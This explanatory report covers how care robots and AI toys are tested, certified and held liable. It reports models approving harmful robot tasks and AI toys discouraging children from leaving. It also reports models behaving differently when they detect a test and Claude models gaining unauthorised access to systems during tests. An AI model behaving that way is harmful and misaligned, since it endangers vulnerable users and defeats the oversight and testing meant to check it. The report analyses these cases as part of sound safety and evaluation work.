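Some model developers instead write a description of how the model should behave and train the model on it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes one way to do this. A model answers a difficult request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

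After this training, the model contains no rule that an engineer can read. A model that has learned to take children's disclosures seriously may respond well to a secret that nobody foresaw, whereas a rule applies only when its exact trigger occurs. However, nobody can check the trained model for conflicts in advance. A description that asks a robot to respect the woman's wishes and protect her health contains the same conflict as the rules about tablets, but the model resolves it differently from one conversation to the next, and the family learns how only afterwards.

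In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried written principles on robots and introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests that draws partly on hospital injury reports. With the best set of principles, which software had generated, models agreed with people's judgements of what a robot should do in 84.3% of cases. Those principles worked better than principles written by people or no principles at all.

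A sensible manufacturer would use both rules and training. It would write rules for the few acts that a robot must never commit and can reliably recognise, such as handing over a second dose from a coded box. It would rely on training for matters such as the tone of a refusal or how the robot responds when someone tells it a secret. A program outside the model needs to enforce the rules, and the trained behaviour needs extensive testing.

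### Tests of robot instructions

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would approve harmful tasks for a robot. The researchers told four chatbots, all available in December 2023, that a model was controlling a robot with arms, cameras and a telephone. Each chatbot then rated tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, including ordinary chores and 31 harmful tasks such as theft, blackmail and poisoning.

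| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was to take away a user's mobility aid and put it in a corner. Nothing in the instruction suggested that the user had agreed. The task is a good test for care because it looks like tidying, and a cleaner might innocently do the same, but someone who needs a walking frame to stand up cannot fetch it from the corner.

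The chatbots also rejected harmful tasks more reliably when the harm was named than when it was only described. All four rejected a task called sexual predation, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The chatbots wrongly approved or rejected about a fifth of all tasks when the researchers asked only how difficult each task was, and about an eighth when the researchers also asked whether it was acceptable. A robot manufacturer could easily add a similar check before each action.

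To study disrespect rather than danger, the researchers also asked which facial expression a robot should show to different people. In one version, GPT-3.5 chose a neutral or happy face for most people, pity for blind or mute people, and sadness for paralysed people and amputees. Collision tests would not detect a care robot that treated residents this way.

These results come from three-year-old chatbots, a single run of the safety test under each condition, and written ratings rather than a moving robot. They do not show how often a current model would take a walking frame away. Azeem and colleagues treat a single dangerous failure as enough to call a system unsafe, as engineers do with a critical aircraft part in early flight tests. That is a reasonable rule for stopping a launch, but passing every test does not show that a system is safe. Even if the 31 tasks were a random sample of harmful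 requests, a model that rejected them all could still accept up to about 9% of such requests.

ASIMOV's second version focuses on physical danger. According to Eide and Holt, it tests whether models understand how people get hurt, stay within the limits of a particular robot body, and notice danger developing in a video. They report that every leading model of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits in at least 30% of cases. They cite this figure as evidence that models would fail the insulin case, but the evidence is weak, because a model that misjudges how much its gripper can carry may still be good at saying no and calling a nurse.

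Researchers have also written tests of how chatbots respond to children. *MinorBench* (Khoo and colleagues, 2025) found that six models differed substantially in how reliably they refused unsuitable requests, and that the developer's standing instructions to the model affected the results. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) has 200 prompts covering two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. The grandson is too young for either group. Both tests also mainly reward refusal, which is the wrong response to a child who says someone is hurting him.

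### What consumer groups found in AI toys

The best evidence about products on sale comes from consumer groups that buy toys and talk to them. The American consumer organisation PIRG tested four toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Some discussed sexual topics at length or explained where to find knives and matches. Two sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when the testers said they had to go.

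PIRG tested seven toys a year later. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a stuffed panda and a plastic bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The company that markets the bunny for children as young as three had promised a review after bad results in 2025, but the toy failed again. In both toys, the filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tries a toy for five minutes in a shop sees the filters when they are most reliable.

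Companies can fix some of this. PIRG's worst result in 2025 was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI suspended the company a day after PIRG's report. FoloToy took the bear off sale for a time. In the 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that PIRG also found that the learning robot Miko 3 protested less often than before when testers ended a conversation.

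Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, was less favourable. Researchers used accounts for children aged 6 to 13, asked the toys prepared questions and also played with them freely. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and risky behaviour.

That figure comes from tests that included prepared questions on sensitive topics, so it is not the rate in ordinary play. Common Sense Media contrasts it with the 4% of parents of users who said their child's toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the real rate is much higher. But the first number is a share of outputs, and the second is a share of parents. If more than a quarter of outputs in ordinary play were unsuitable, nearly every family would have had one within minutes. The testers probably provoked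 far more bad answers than children do, and parents probably miss many of the ones children do get. A third of parents of users said they did not know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

A third kind of failure is relaying harmful messages. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that one toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. A care robot that relays messages needs some way to screen them, since a child may take an instruction from the robot more seriously than one from a stranger.

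These tests quickly led to restrictions on sales. Amazon removed many AI toys in late 2026, and Giella reports that brands now need Amazon's approval to sell them. California's four-year ban, still a bill in January, became law in September and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban on chatbot toys for children of 12 and under follows on 22 February. None of these measures distinguishes good toys from bad ones. Amazon removed Miko's toys too, although Miko says PIRG's report named it as having the most consistent safety guardrails.

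### Why one good run proves little

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Murray and colleagues report that the two toys that discouraged testers from leaving did so only sometimes. A tester who said goodbye only once could easily have missed this behavior.

Repetition matters more in care than in most uses of AI, because the same person makes the same request every day. Suppose the example robot correctly refuses a second dose 98% of the time. If the woman asks once a day for 30 days, the chance that it refuses every time is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A robot that almost any tester would pass therefore has about a 45% chance of giving her a double dose within a month.

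Polite-sounding models also differ widely in how many harmful tasks they accept. In the tests by Azeem and colleagues, HuggingChat accepted ten of the 31 harmful tasks and Copilot only one. A manufacturer therefore has to test the particular model inside its robot, because good results for another model are weak evidence that this one is safe.

A single demonstration proves very little, because a model that gives a dangerous answer in 60% of runs would still pass one run 40% of the time. Even over 20 runs, a model with a 4% rate of dangerous answers would have a 44% chance of giving none.

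A thorough test of the grandson's secret would therefore need many versions of it. A tester might write three harmless secrets and three dangerous ones, phrase each in five ways, and place each version after conversations of four different lengths, since filters weaken as a conversation goes on. Repeating every combination ten times makes 1,200 runs, which a computer can simulate in an afternoon. For each run, the tester would record whether the robot promised silence, whether it told a suitable adult about a real danger, and whether it warned the boy that it would. The tester would also record whether the robot kept harmless secrets, such as the birthday card, because otherwise a robot that reported everything would get full marks.

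A perfect score would put the failure rate below about 0.25%, but only for those six secrets. Ten repeats of one conversation also provide much less evidence than ten different conversations. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test after every update that changed the model.

### The Sharkeys and robot nannies

Some effects of a robot's conduct take years to appear, so repeating short tests will not reveal them. Noel and Amanda Sharkey raised the most serious of these in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). They observed that companies were already developing robots to mind children, and that children treated robots as companions. In one study they cited, toddlers at a Californian nursery spent five months with a small humanoid and gradually began to touch it much as they touched each other.

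The Sharkeys then turned to attachment, the bond that a small child forms with its carers. Psychologists think a secure bond depends on a carer who notices the child's signals and responds well to them. A robot can imitate this well enough to hold a child's attention, but the Sharkeys doubted that it could really provide such care. They concluded that a child who spent long hours with a robot in place of a parent might suffer lasting emotional harm. They also objected that such a robot deceives the child by seeming to care. They were not worried about a child playing with a robot for an hour.

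The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied in the same journal with *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage*. The main question is what the robot replaces. An hour with a robot that asks good questions may be better than an hour alone in front of a television, but worse than an hour with an interested grandmother.

Sixteen years later, nobody has tested the Sharkeys' main prediction, because hardly any child has had a robot as a main carer. There is now evidence for some of the earlier steps in their argument. Children do get attached, which is why Moxie's maker offered parents a letter when the company closed. Companies also design toys to encourage attachment. Common Sense Media found toys that remembered earlier conversations, used the child's name and called themselves friends, although only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion and 56% explicitly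 did not. Some of the toys limit free use, so a child's attachment gives the family a reason to keep paying.

Some members of the public share the Sharkeys' worry. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on wellbeing robots with 22 people, who talked mainly about emotional rather than physical safety. One participant asked whether a relationship with a robot might distort how a child learns to attach to people. The sample was tiny and came from events at one university, and the workshops recorded people's concerns without testing how robots affect children.

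Older people formed their attachments long ago, so for them the more likely harm is that a robot gives their families an excuse to visit less. The Sharkeys' *Granny and the robots* (2012) lists reduced human contact among its main concerns about robots in eldercare. Demand for robot companionship is strong. China Daily reports that advance orders for UBTech's U1 were more than ten times the company's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025.

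Testers can measure what a robot does to encourage attachment, though they cannot measure attachment itself in a laboratory. They could end a conversation in 200 different ways and count how often the robot protests, says it will be lonely or offers another story. For older users, they could count how often it suggests phoning a friend. Miko 3's improvement suggests that a manufacturer can change such behaviour once someone measures it. Researchers would still need to follow children for years to learn whether this behaviour affects them, and the new American bans will leave fewer children to follow, whatever harm they prevent.

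### Objections and replies

Many people dislike the word "character" for a machine. A robot has no conscience, and the word could encourage families to trust it as they would a kind person. A company could also use the word to talk as if the robot, and not its manufacturer, had decided to hide the tablets. These are good reasons to keep the word out of advertisements.

Words such as "output" describe single acts, but a daughter choosing a robot needs to know its pattern of behaviour, including what it will probably do in situations that nobody tested. The definition used here refers only to behaviour and leaves the manufacturer responsible for it. It also allows that a robot may have no settled character. Similarly, Hartshorne and May (1928), in *Studies in Deceit*, tested thousands of schoolchildren and found that those who cheated in one situation were often honest in another. Testers should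 not assume that a robot is more consistent than their measurements show.

A harder objection is that families and cultures disagree about good treatment. When a woman with dementia asks for her dead husband, some carers gently tell her that he has died, some change the subject, and some say he is at work. Each group can find the others cruel. A manufacturer in Shenzhen or California has no obvious right to decide how a robot should answer her in Naples. Calinescu and colleagues accept that engineers often cannot know a user's social and cultural preferences until the robot is in use, and that letting robots adapt while keeping their formal guarantees remains an unsolved problem.

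Families disagree about some of a robot's conduct, but hardly any want one that takes away a walking frame, tells a child where the knives are or promises to hide abuse. A manufacturer can prohibit this conduct in every robot and provide settings for other matters, such as forms of address, religious customs and the answer about the husband.

The daughter bought the robot and has the app that controls its settings, so every setting gives her some power over her mother. The choices her mother makes while she still can should therefore take priority, and the robot should notify her mother when someone changes one. This will not satisfy families who believe that such decisions belong to the eldest child, and no design can be neutral on that question.

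Finally, a model may behave better when it detects a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Shown one of each, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at detecting tests. A robot might therefore refuse to keep a grandson's secret when it recognises that a tester invented him, but agree to keep a real grandson's secret.

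This weakens every result described above, but testers can reduce the problem. They can build tests from real recordings, used with permission, which contain fewer signs that the scene is artificial. They can also place a trained actor in a real flat for a week, as shops use mystery customers. The most useful check is to compare how the robot behaves in tests and in homes, because a gap between the two is a warning. Someone would have to review what the robot says to people in private, so the woman would have to give up some privacy to find out whether the robot is honest with her.

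## Who vouches for a robot's conduct

The daughter cannot run 1,200 test conversations before she buys a robot, so she has to rely on what other people say about it. Members of the public asked how they could know that a robot was safe when Axelsson and colleagues held workshops on wellbeing robots. Axelsson and colleagues note that several commercial services audit AI that has no body, but few do so for robots.

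An attestation is a signed or published statement by a named party that a robot or model has specified properties. The table lists the parties behind the example robot, but not all of them make attestations.

| Party | What it signs or publishes | What it has seen | Whom it addresses | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | System card, description of intended character, technical documentation | The model's training and tests | The public, regulators and companies that build on the model | Fines for faulty EU documentation; otherwise mainly a worse reputation |
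| Manufacturer | Declaration of conformity | The robot and the training of its control policy | Authorities and buyers | Recall, fines and compensation claims |
| Notified body | Certificate for the person detector | The detector's design and test results | The manufacturer | Loss of its authorisation; damages in some countries |
| Family, as operator | The purchase contract and the app's settings | The flat and the woman | The manufacturer | Usually no penalty |
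| Remote operator | A contract with an employer | Live pictures from the flat | The employer | Dismissal, or prosecution for a crime |

Only the manufacturer signs for the whole robot. Its declaration states that the robot complies with the law, but the law has few rules on conduct. A care home that used the robot would also answer to an inspector for its residents' care, while the family does not answer to anyone.

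### What the model developer publishes

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, test results and known faults. Some developers also publish the description of good conduct that they train the model on. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. A developer can fail to achieve an intention without having said anything false. If a robot running Claude flattered the woman into skipping her day centre, the document would show that Anthropic had intended otherwise, but it would not give her daughter a promise to enforce.

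According to Anthropic, the constitution applies to its general-access models, and some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A manufacturer therefore needs to know which kind it is buying. If the manufacturer then trains the model further on its own recordings, the developer's description of the model may no longer be accurate.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This must include at least the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the forms of input and output it handles, and the type and origin of its training data. Evaluation results go in a separate file, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. A robot manufacturer could therefore receive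 complete documentation with no figures on how the model answers confused people, though it could argue that a known weakness of this kind is a "limitation" the developer must disclose.

Most free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties. For other models, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California has barred large developers since January 2026 from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But its definition of that risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so the ban doesn't cover a false claim about a model's patience with people who have dementia.

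### People who see into the home

A person may control a home robot for part of the day. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it said that its staff would guide the robot remotely through tasks it had not learned. Owners would approve these sessions, and could blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits. These controls are useful, but they protect the owner. In the example, the owner is the daughter, and her mother may not know that a stranger can see her in her nightdress.

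Privacy law applies to the company that employs a robot's remote operator, but it does not require the kind of vetting that a carer undergoes. In England, an employer must check whether someone is barred from care work before letting them give personal care, such as helping an older person to eat or wash. An operator who uses a robot to feed someone is arguably giving personal care. One who only fetches cups probably isn't, although he may be able to read a bank statement left on a table. If an operator works abroad, the English checking service usually cannot access his criminal record there.

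Remote control also affects what a test of the robot's conduct proves. If a robot comforted a crying child well in a demonstration, a kind person may have been operating it. Good test results for the conversation model do not apply while a person is operating the robot remotely. The manufacturer should publish how much of the robot's work people do, and the robot should announce aloud when someone connects, because an older woman with poor eyesight may miss a coloured light.

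### How families and care providers vet a person

Before a carer starts work, English care providers must obtain, among other things, proof of identity, a criminal record check, evidence of conduct in earlier care jobs and an explanation of any gaps in employment. The table compares the main checks with their nearest counterparts for robots.

| Check on a carer | Nearest counterpart for a robot | What the counterpart leaves out |
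|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and version of the safety software | The version of the conversation model |
| Criminal record and barred list | Public databases of dangerous products | Bad conduct that no authority has treated as a product danger |
| References | Customer reviews and published trials | The experience of people who cannot write a review |
| Training in care | The developer's training of the model | A set syllabus and an outside assessor |
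| Supervision | Software logs and staged releases | Someone in the room |
| Removal from a register | Withdrawal or recall of the product | The same model in another company's robot |

The last row shows the most serious gap. A nurse can be struck off a register, and so can many care workers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. England has no such register for care workers, but a provider must notify the service that keeps the barred list when it removes a carer for harming a resident, or when the carer resigns before it can. If a manufacturer drops a conversation model because it told residents that their tablets were sweets, the manufacturer need not warn its competitors, and one of them could launch a robot with the same model a week later.

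Vetting people also has well-known weaknesses. A criminal record check finds only those already known to the police, and a family that hires a carer directly can skip most of these steps. A robot is easier to test than a job applicant in one respect, because testers can put a copy of its model through thousands of situations without harming anyone.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a woman who has already taken her heart tablets asks the robot for them again. For the robot to refuse, its speech software has to recognize the request, its memory has to contain a record of the first dose, and its conversation model has to produce a refusal. Different companies supply these parts, and each accurately reports that its part works 98% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them leads to a second dose, the robot refuses correctly in 0.98³, or about 94%, of cases. Its failure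 rate is therefore about 6%, roughly three times the 2% rate of each part.

The model developer tested text and perhaps speech, but never saw this robot holding a box of tablets. The manufacturer knows the gripper but not the examples that taught the model when to give in. The notified body examined whether the robot detects people, and any other laboratory probably tested the robot's body. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate such robots. They also ask whether these robots need a specialist regulator, a question governments have not settled.

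Someone therefore has to test the assembled robot and formally vouch for the result. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate because it chose the parts and only it can change how they fit together.

### What a certifier owes the public

A certifier's customer is the manufacturer, but most people who rely on the certificate have no direct relationship with either. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants made by the French company PIP, which had filled them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. She had them removed and sued the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. As PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always by appointment. Schmitt argued that checking the company's invoices would have exposed the fraud.

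The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies are involved in certification to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when a negligent body must compensate them. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

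The judgment concerned medical devices, but a court could well apply the same reasoning to the notified body that approved the example robot's person detector. Under that reasoning, if the daughter reported that the robot had driven into her mother as she lay on the floor, the notified body could not ignore the report. Without such a warning, it might have no duty to check that the detector being sold was the one it had approved. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits of manufacturers with certified quality systems at least once every five years. A company can replace a trained model far more easily than a factory's stock of silicone, but machinery law allows unannounced visits without requiring them.

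### What insiders may know

The people most likely to have seen a robot's faults work for its manufacturer. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure, sued it in November 2025. He alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also claimed that the company gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors, and dismissed him days after his most direct complaints. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

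The allegations are unproven, but true or not, they concern internal impact tests and safety plans that a buyer could not examine. An attestation should therefore name the person in charge of safety, and the company should have to announce when that person refuses to sign it or leaves the company. The EU's whistleblower directive already protects employees who report breaches of product safety law. It would give less protection to an engineer who complained that a robot manipulates lonely people in ways the law allows.

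### Independent audits of developers

AI developers have begun to let outsiders check their claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out such aims.

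This October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could judge whether the argument held together but could not check the underlying facts. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it but did neither.

Anthropic has since given METR far more access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators now have access comparable to an employee's and can publish without a company veto. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say they depended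 on redacted material. Readers learned more about METR's opinion than from the October review, but they had to take more of it on trust.

Even a limited audit can make a company look harder at its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case, which staff found while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. A robot manufacturer might make similar discoveries if an outsider asked for every conversation in which a resident had mentioned medication.

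Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the firms they assess. It also says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Critics doubt that such auditors can restrain the companies they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about ties is reasonable, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did criticize the company, concluding that its February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The objection about authority is harder to answer because, unlike a bank, which cannot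 dismiss its government supervisor, a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it, because companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Her argument is strong for that risk but weaker for care robots, where a competent tester can check a claim such as "This robot hands over a second dose in fewer than one case in 500".

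The main limitation of these audits for the woman in the flat is their subject matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with catastrophic dangers such as misaligned models and biological weapons, so an auditor could confirm all of it without learning whether the model respects an old woman's refusal.

### Certifying a robot's judgement

Eide and Holt propose a scheme specifically for robots, called Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC). A laboratory first tests the AI model for physical safety. An independent body then tests the whole robot's judgement, for example whether it recognises that it has no authority to give a resident insulin. Finally, the care home and a named person authorise one robot to do one kind of task at one site. A robot authorised to deliver meals in one home would not be authorised to help residents walk, or to deliver meals elsewhere.

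Several features of the scheme suit care. Evidence from a care home does not count towards permission to work in a private household, where conditions differ and fewer people are watching. Physically helping someone always requires live supervision. A robot that keeps learning on site may have less autonomy than one whose model is frozen. A high average also does not make up for a low score in one area. In the worked example, a meal-delivery robot averages 857 points but scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below a minimum of 750, so it gets only conditional approval and stays under closer supervision.

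The numbers are much less convincing than the structure. To work with more autonomy in a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows at most one intervention in 400 hours. A robot whose true intervention rate was three times the limit would still have about a 20% chance of passing. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals without experimental support. They also have not fully specified how testers would build or score the scenarios, so 920 points for knowing when not to act does not correspond to any known failure rate.

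The named person in the flat would presumably be the daughter, who knows least about the software. If her mother's robot needed the same 400 hours, someone would have to sit with it for 40 ten-hour days. At $20 an hour, that would cost $8,000, two-fifths of the price of a NEO. The rule on injuries could also backfire. Any harm to a vulnerable person automatically revokes the permission, so a family that depends on the robot would have a reason not to report a bruise.

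Eide and Holt's company, Wybe Labs, wrote both the judgement test and the authorisation rules. To their credit, Eide and Holt present ARC as a draft for testing and leave open who may issue or revoke certificates, so ARC currently certifies nothing.

### Certificates for management and ethics

Manufacturers can already obtain certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how managers review them. Auditors examine the company's procedures rather than its robots' conduct. A manufacturer could keep its certificate after recording the risk that its robot hides tablets in yoghurt, assigning that risk to a manager, and accepting it.

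The engineering association IEEE has a series of ethics standards, including IEEE 7000, which describes how designers should identify users' values and turn them into requirements, and IEEE 7001, which covers transparency. Perlo and colleagues point out that the series is voluntary, which limits its effect. IEEE also certifies products against criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These certificates come closer to covering a robot's conduct. A company that has listened to older people about their values will probably build a better robot, but a family still needs to know how the finished robot behaved in tests.

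### A usable attestation

Perlo and colleagues recommend that governments require safety evaluations and certification before such robots go into public use, along with "model cards" that describe how developers trained them. For care, test results for the assembled robot matter more than the description of training. The table uses invented figures to show what an attestation for the example robot might contain. The upper limits are at 95% confidence.

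| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Robot software 4.2, with a digital fingerprint for the control policy, the conversation model and its standing instructions, and the speech software |
| User and setting | An adult with early dementia in a private flat, with a young child visiting |
| Second dose of tablets, simulated | 3,000 varied conversations; 2 second doses; true rate below 0.21% |
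| Second dose of tablets, real robot | 200 trials in a furnished flat; none; true rate below 1.5% |
| A child's dangerous secret, simulated | 600 conversations; 9 promises of silence; true rate below 2.6% |
| Remote control | No human control during these tests; remote staff handle about 4% of tasks in homes |
| Not tested | People with severe speech difficulties; more than one child at a time |
| Expiry | After six months, or at once if a fingerprint changes; review if the user's condition worsens |
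| Signatories | The manufacturer's head of safety for the whole robot; the developer for the identity of its model; the laboratory for the trials it ran |
| Remedy | Previous version restored within 24 hours, every affected household told, and a refund if the fault remains after 30 days |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The daughter's app can use it to check that the robot in the flat is running the software the laboratory tested. The fingerprint does not show how good the tests were. Eide and Holt, who propose recording certificates on a blockchain, acknowledge that their plan has the same limit.

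Families can understand a small failure rate more easily as the risk over a year. If the woman asks for a second dose once a day, two failures in 3,000 conversations suggest about a 22% chance of at least one double dose in a year. At the upper limit of 0.21%, the chance is about 54%. An honest attestation would include both yearly figures, and having to print them would give a sensible manufacturer reason to fit a lock to the medicine cupboard.

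The expiry rule would be awkward for a company that updates its robots every month, because each update changes a fingerprint. The company would have another reason to send fewer and smaller updates. If a developer replaced its model without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer's statement would become invalid, so manufacturers would have a strong reason to demand advance notice in their contracts.

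Such a statement would have some legal force even if no new law required it. Under EU rules on consumer sales, a producer's public statements help determine what a buyer can reasonably expect. If the robot failed ten times as often as the published rate, the daughter could ask the seller to repair it and claim a refund if that failed. Compensation for an injury is a separate matter. Vague promises such as "caring by design" give her much less to enforce, so lawmakers should require figures for a short list of situations that matter in nearly every home, including medicines, falls and children's disclosures.

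### False reassurance, cost and capture

The most serious objection is that attestations could make families trust robots too much. A daughter who has seen an official-looking attestation may stop checking on her mother. The worst companies may also be the most eager to get one. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from the seal, and its lenient standards made it easy for them to get.

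Published failure rates are less prone to this problem than a seal, because a bad robot would have bad figures. But they work only if someone reads them. Regulators could ban logos and overall scores based on an attestation, and require sellers to show buyers the figures for their own situation before they pay. Some families would still not read them.

Testing costs more per robot for small manufacturers. Suppose a thorough set of tests costs $300,000 per version. A manufacturer with 10,000 robots in homes would pay $30 per robot, while one with 200 would pay $1,500. Large companies might welcome a rule that drove small competitors out of business. A public test centre like Japan's in Tsukuba could reduce the difference by giving all manufacturers access to the same simulated users and furnished flat, provided its staff kept replacing the tests.

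Capture is the danger that testers come to serve the companies they test. It can happen without bribery, because a laboratory that fails its customers' robots will soon lose customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

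Governments could pay for robot testing the same way, through a levy on manufacturers. But random assignment needs a pool of qualified testers, and few organisations can yet test how a robot treats people. Until more can, rechecking a sample of results would be easier to introduce, and the same public centre could do it.

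## Who pays when a care robot causes harm

Testing and honest attestations make injuries rarer, but some people will still get hurt, and liability law decides who pays. The European Union's rules change on 9 December 2026, when *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. Under both, a manufacturer must pay for damage that a defective product causes, even if the company took every reasonable care. The old directive suited products such as kettles and ladders, which hardly change after sale, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

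### Which robots the new EU law covers

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected by one day in May. A product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use. If the manufacturer delivered the example robot to a shop in November, the old law would apply even if the daughter bought it in February.

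An update could arguably bring an older robot under the new law. A recital in the European Union's directive treats a product as newly made available when an update, or an AI system's continuous learning, substantially modifies it. But few updates to a care robot would meet the narrow definition of substantial modification in machinery law.

EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 states by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4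 December.

The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. If a robot injured someone in Vienna before Austria implemented the directive, the court would have to interpret the old Austrian law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed. The victim might also be able to sue the state for any loss that its delay caused. Someone with the same injury in Munich could rely on the new German law.

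The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Januschewsky notes that it removes the €500 that owners of damaged property previously had to bear. The directive does not cover the cost of the defective robot itself, which the buyer has to claim under sales law. It also does not cover invasions of privacy, though data protection law may provide compensation for them.

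Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The recitals describe this as damage that a medical professional has certified, that affects the person's general state of health and that could require treatment. Depression after months of frightening conversations with a robot could qualify, but ordinary loneliness would not.

### Software, speech and the meaning of a defect

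Software is now a product whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions is called a "related service", and the recitals give a voice assistant as an example. Related services count as components, so the manufacturer is liable for the example robot's conversation model as well as its arm.

Information is not a product, and in *Krone* (2021) the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice hurt her ankle. A robot manufacturer could argue that its robot's words are also only information.

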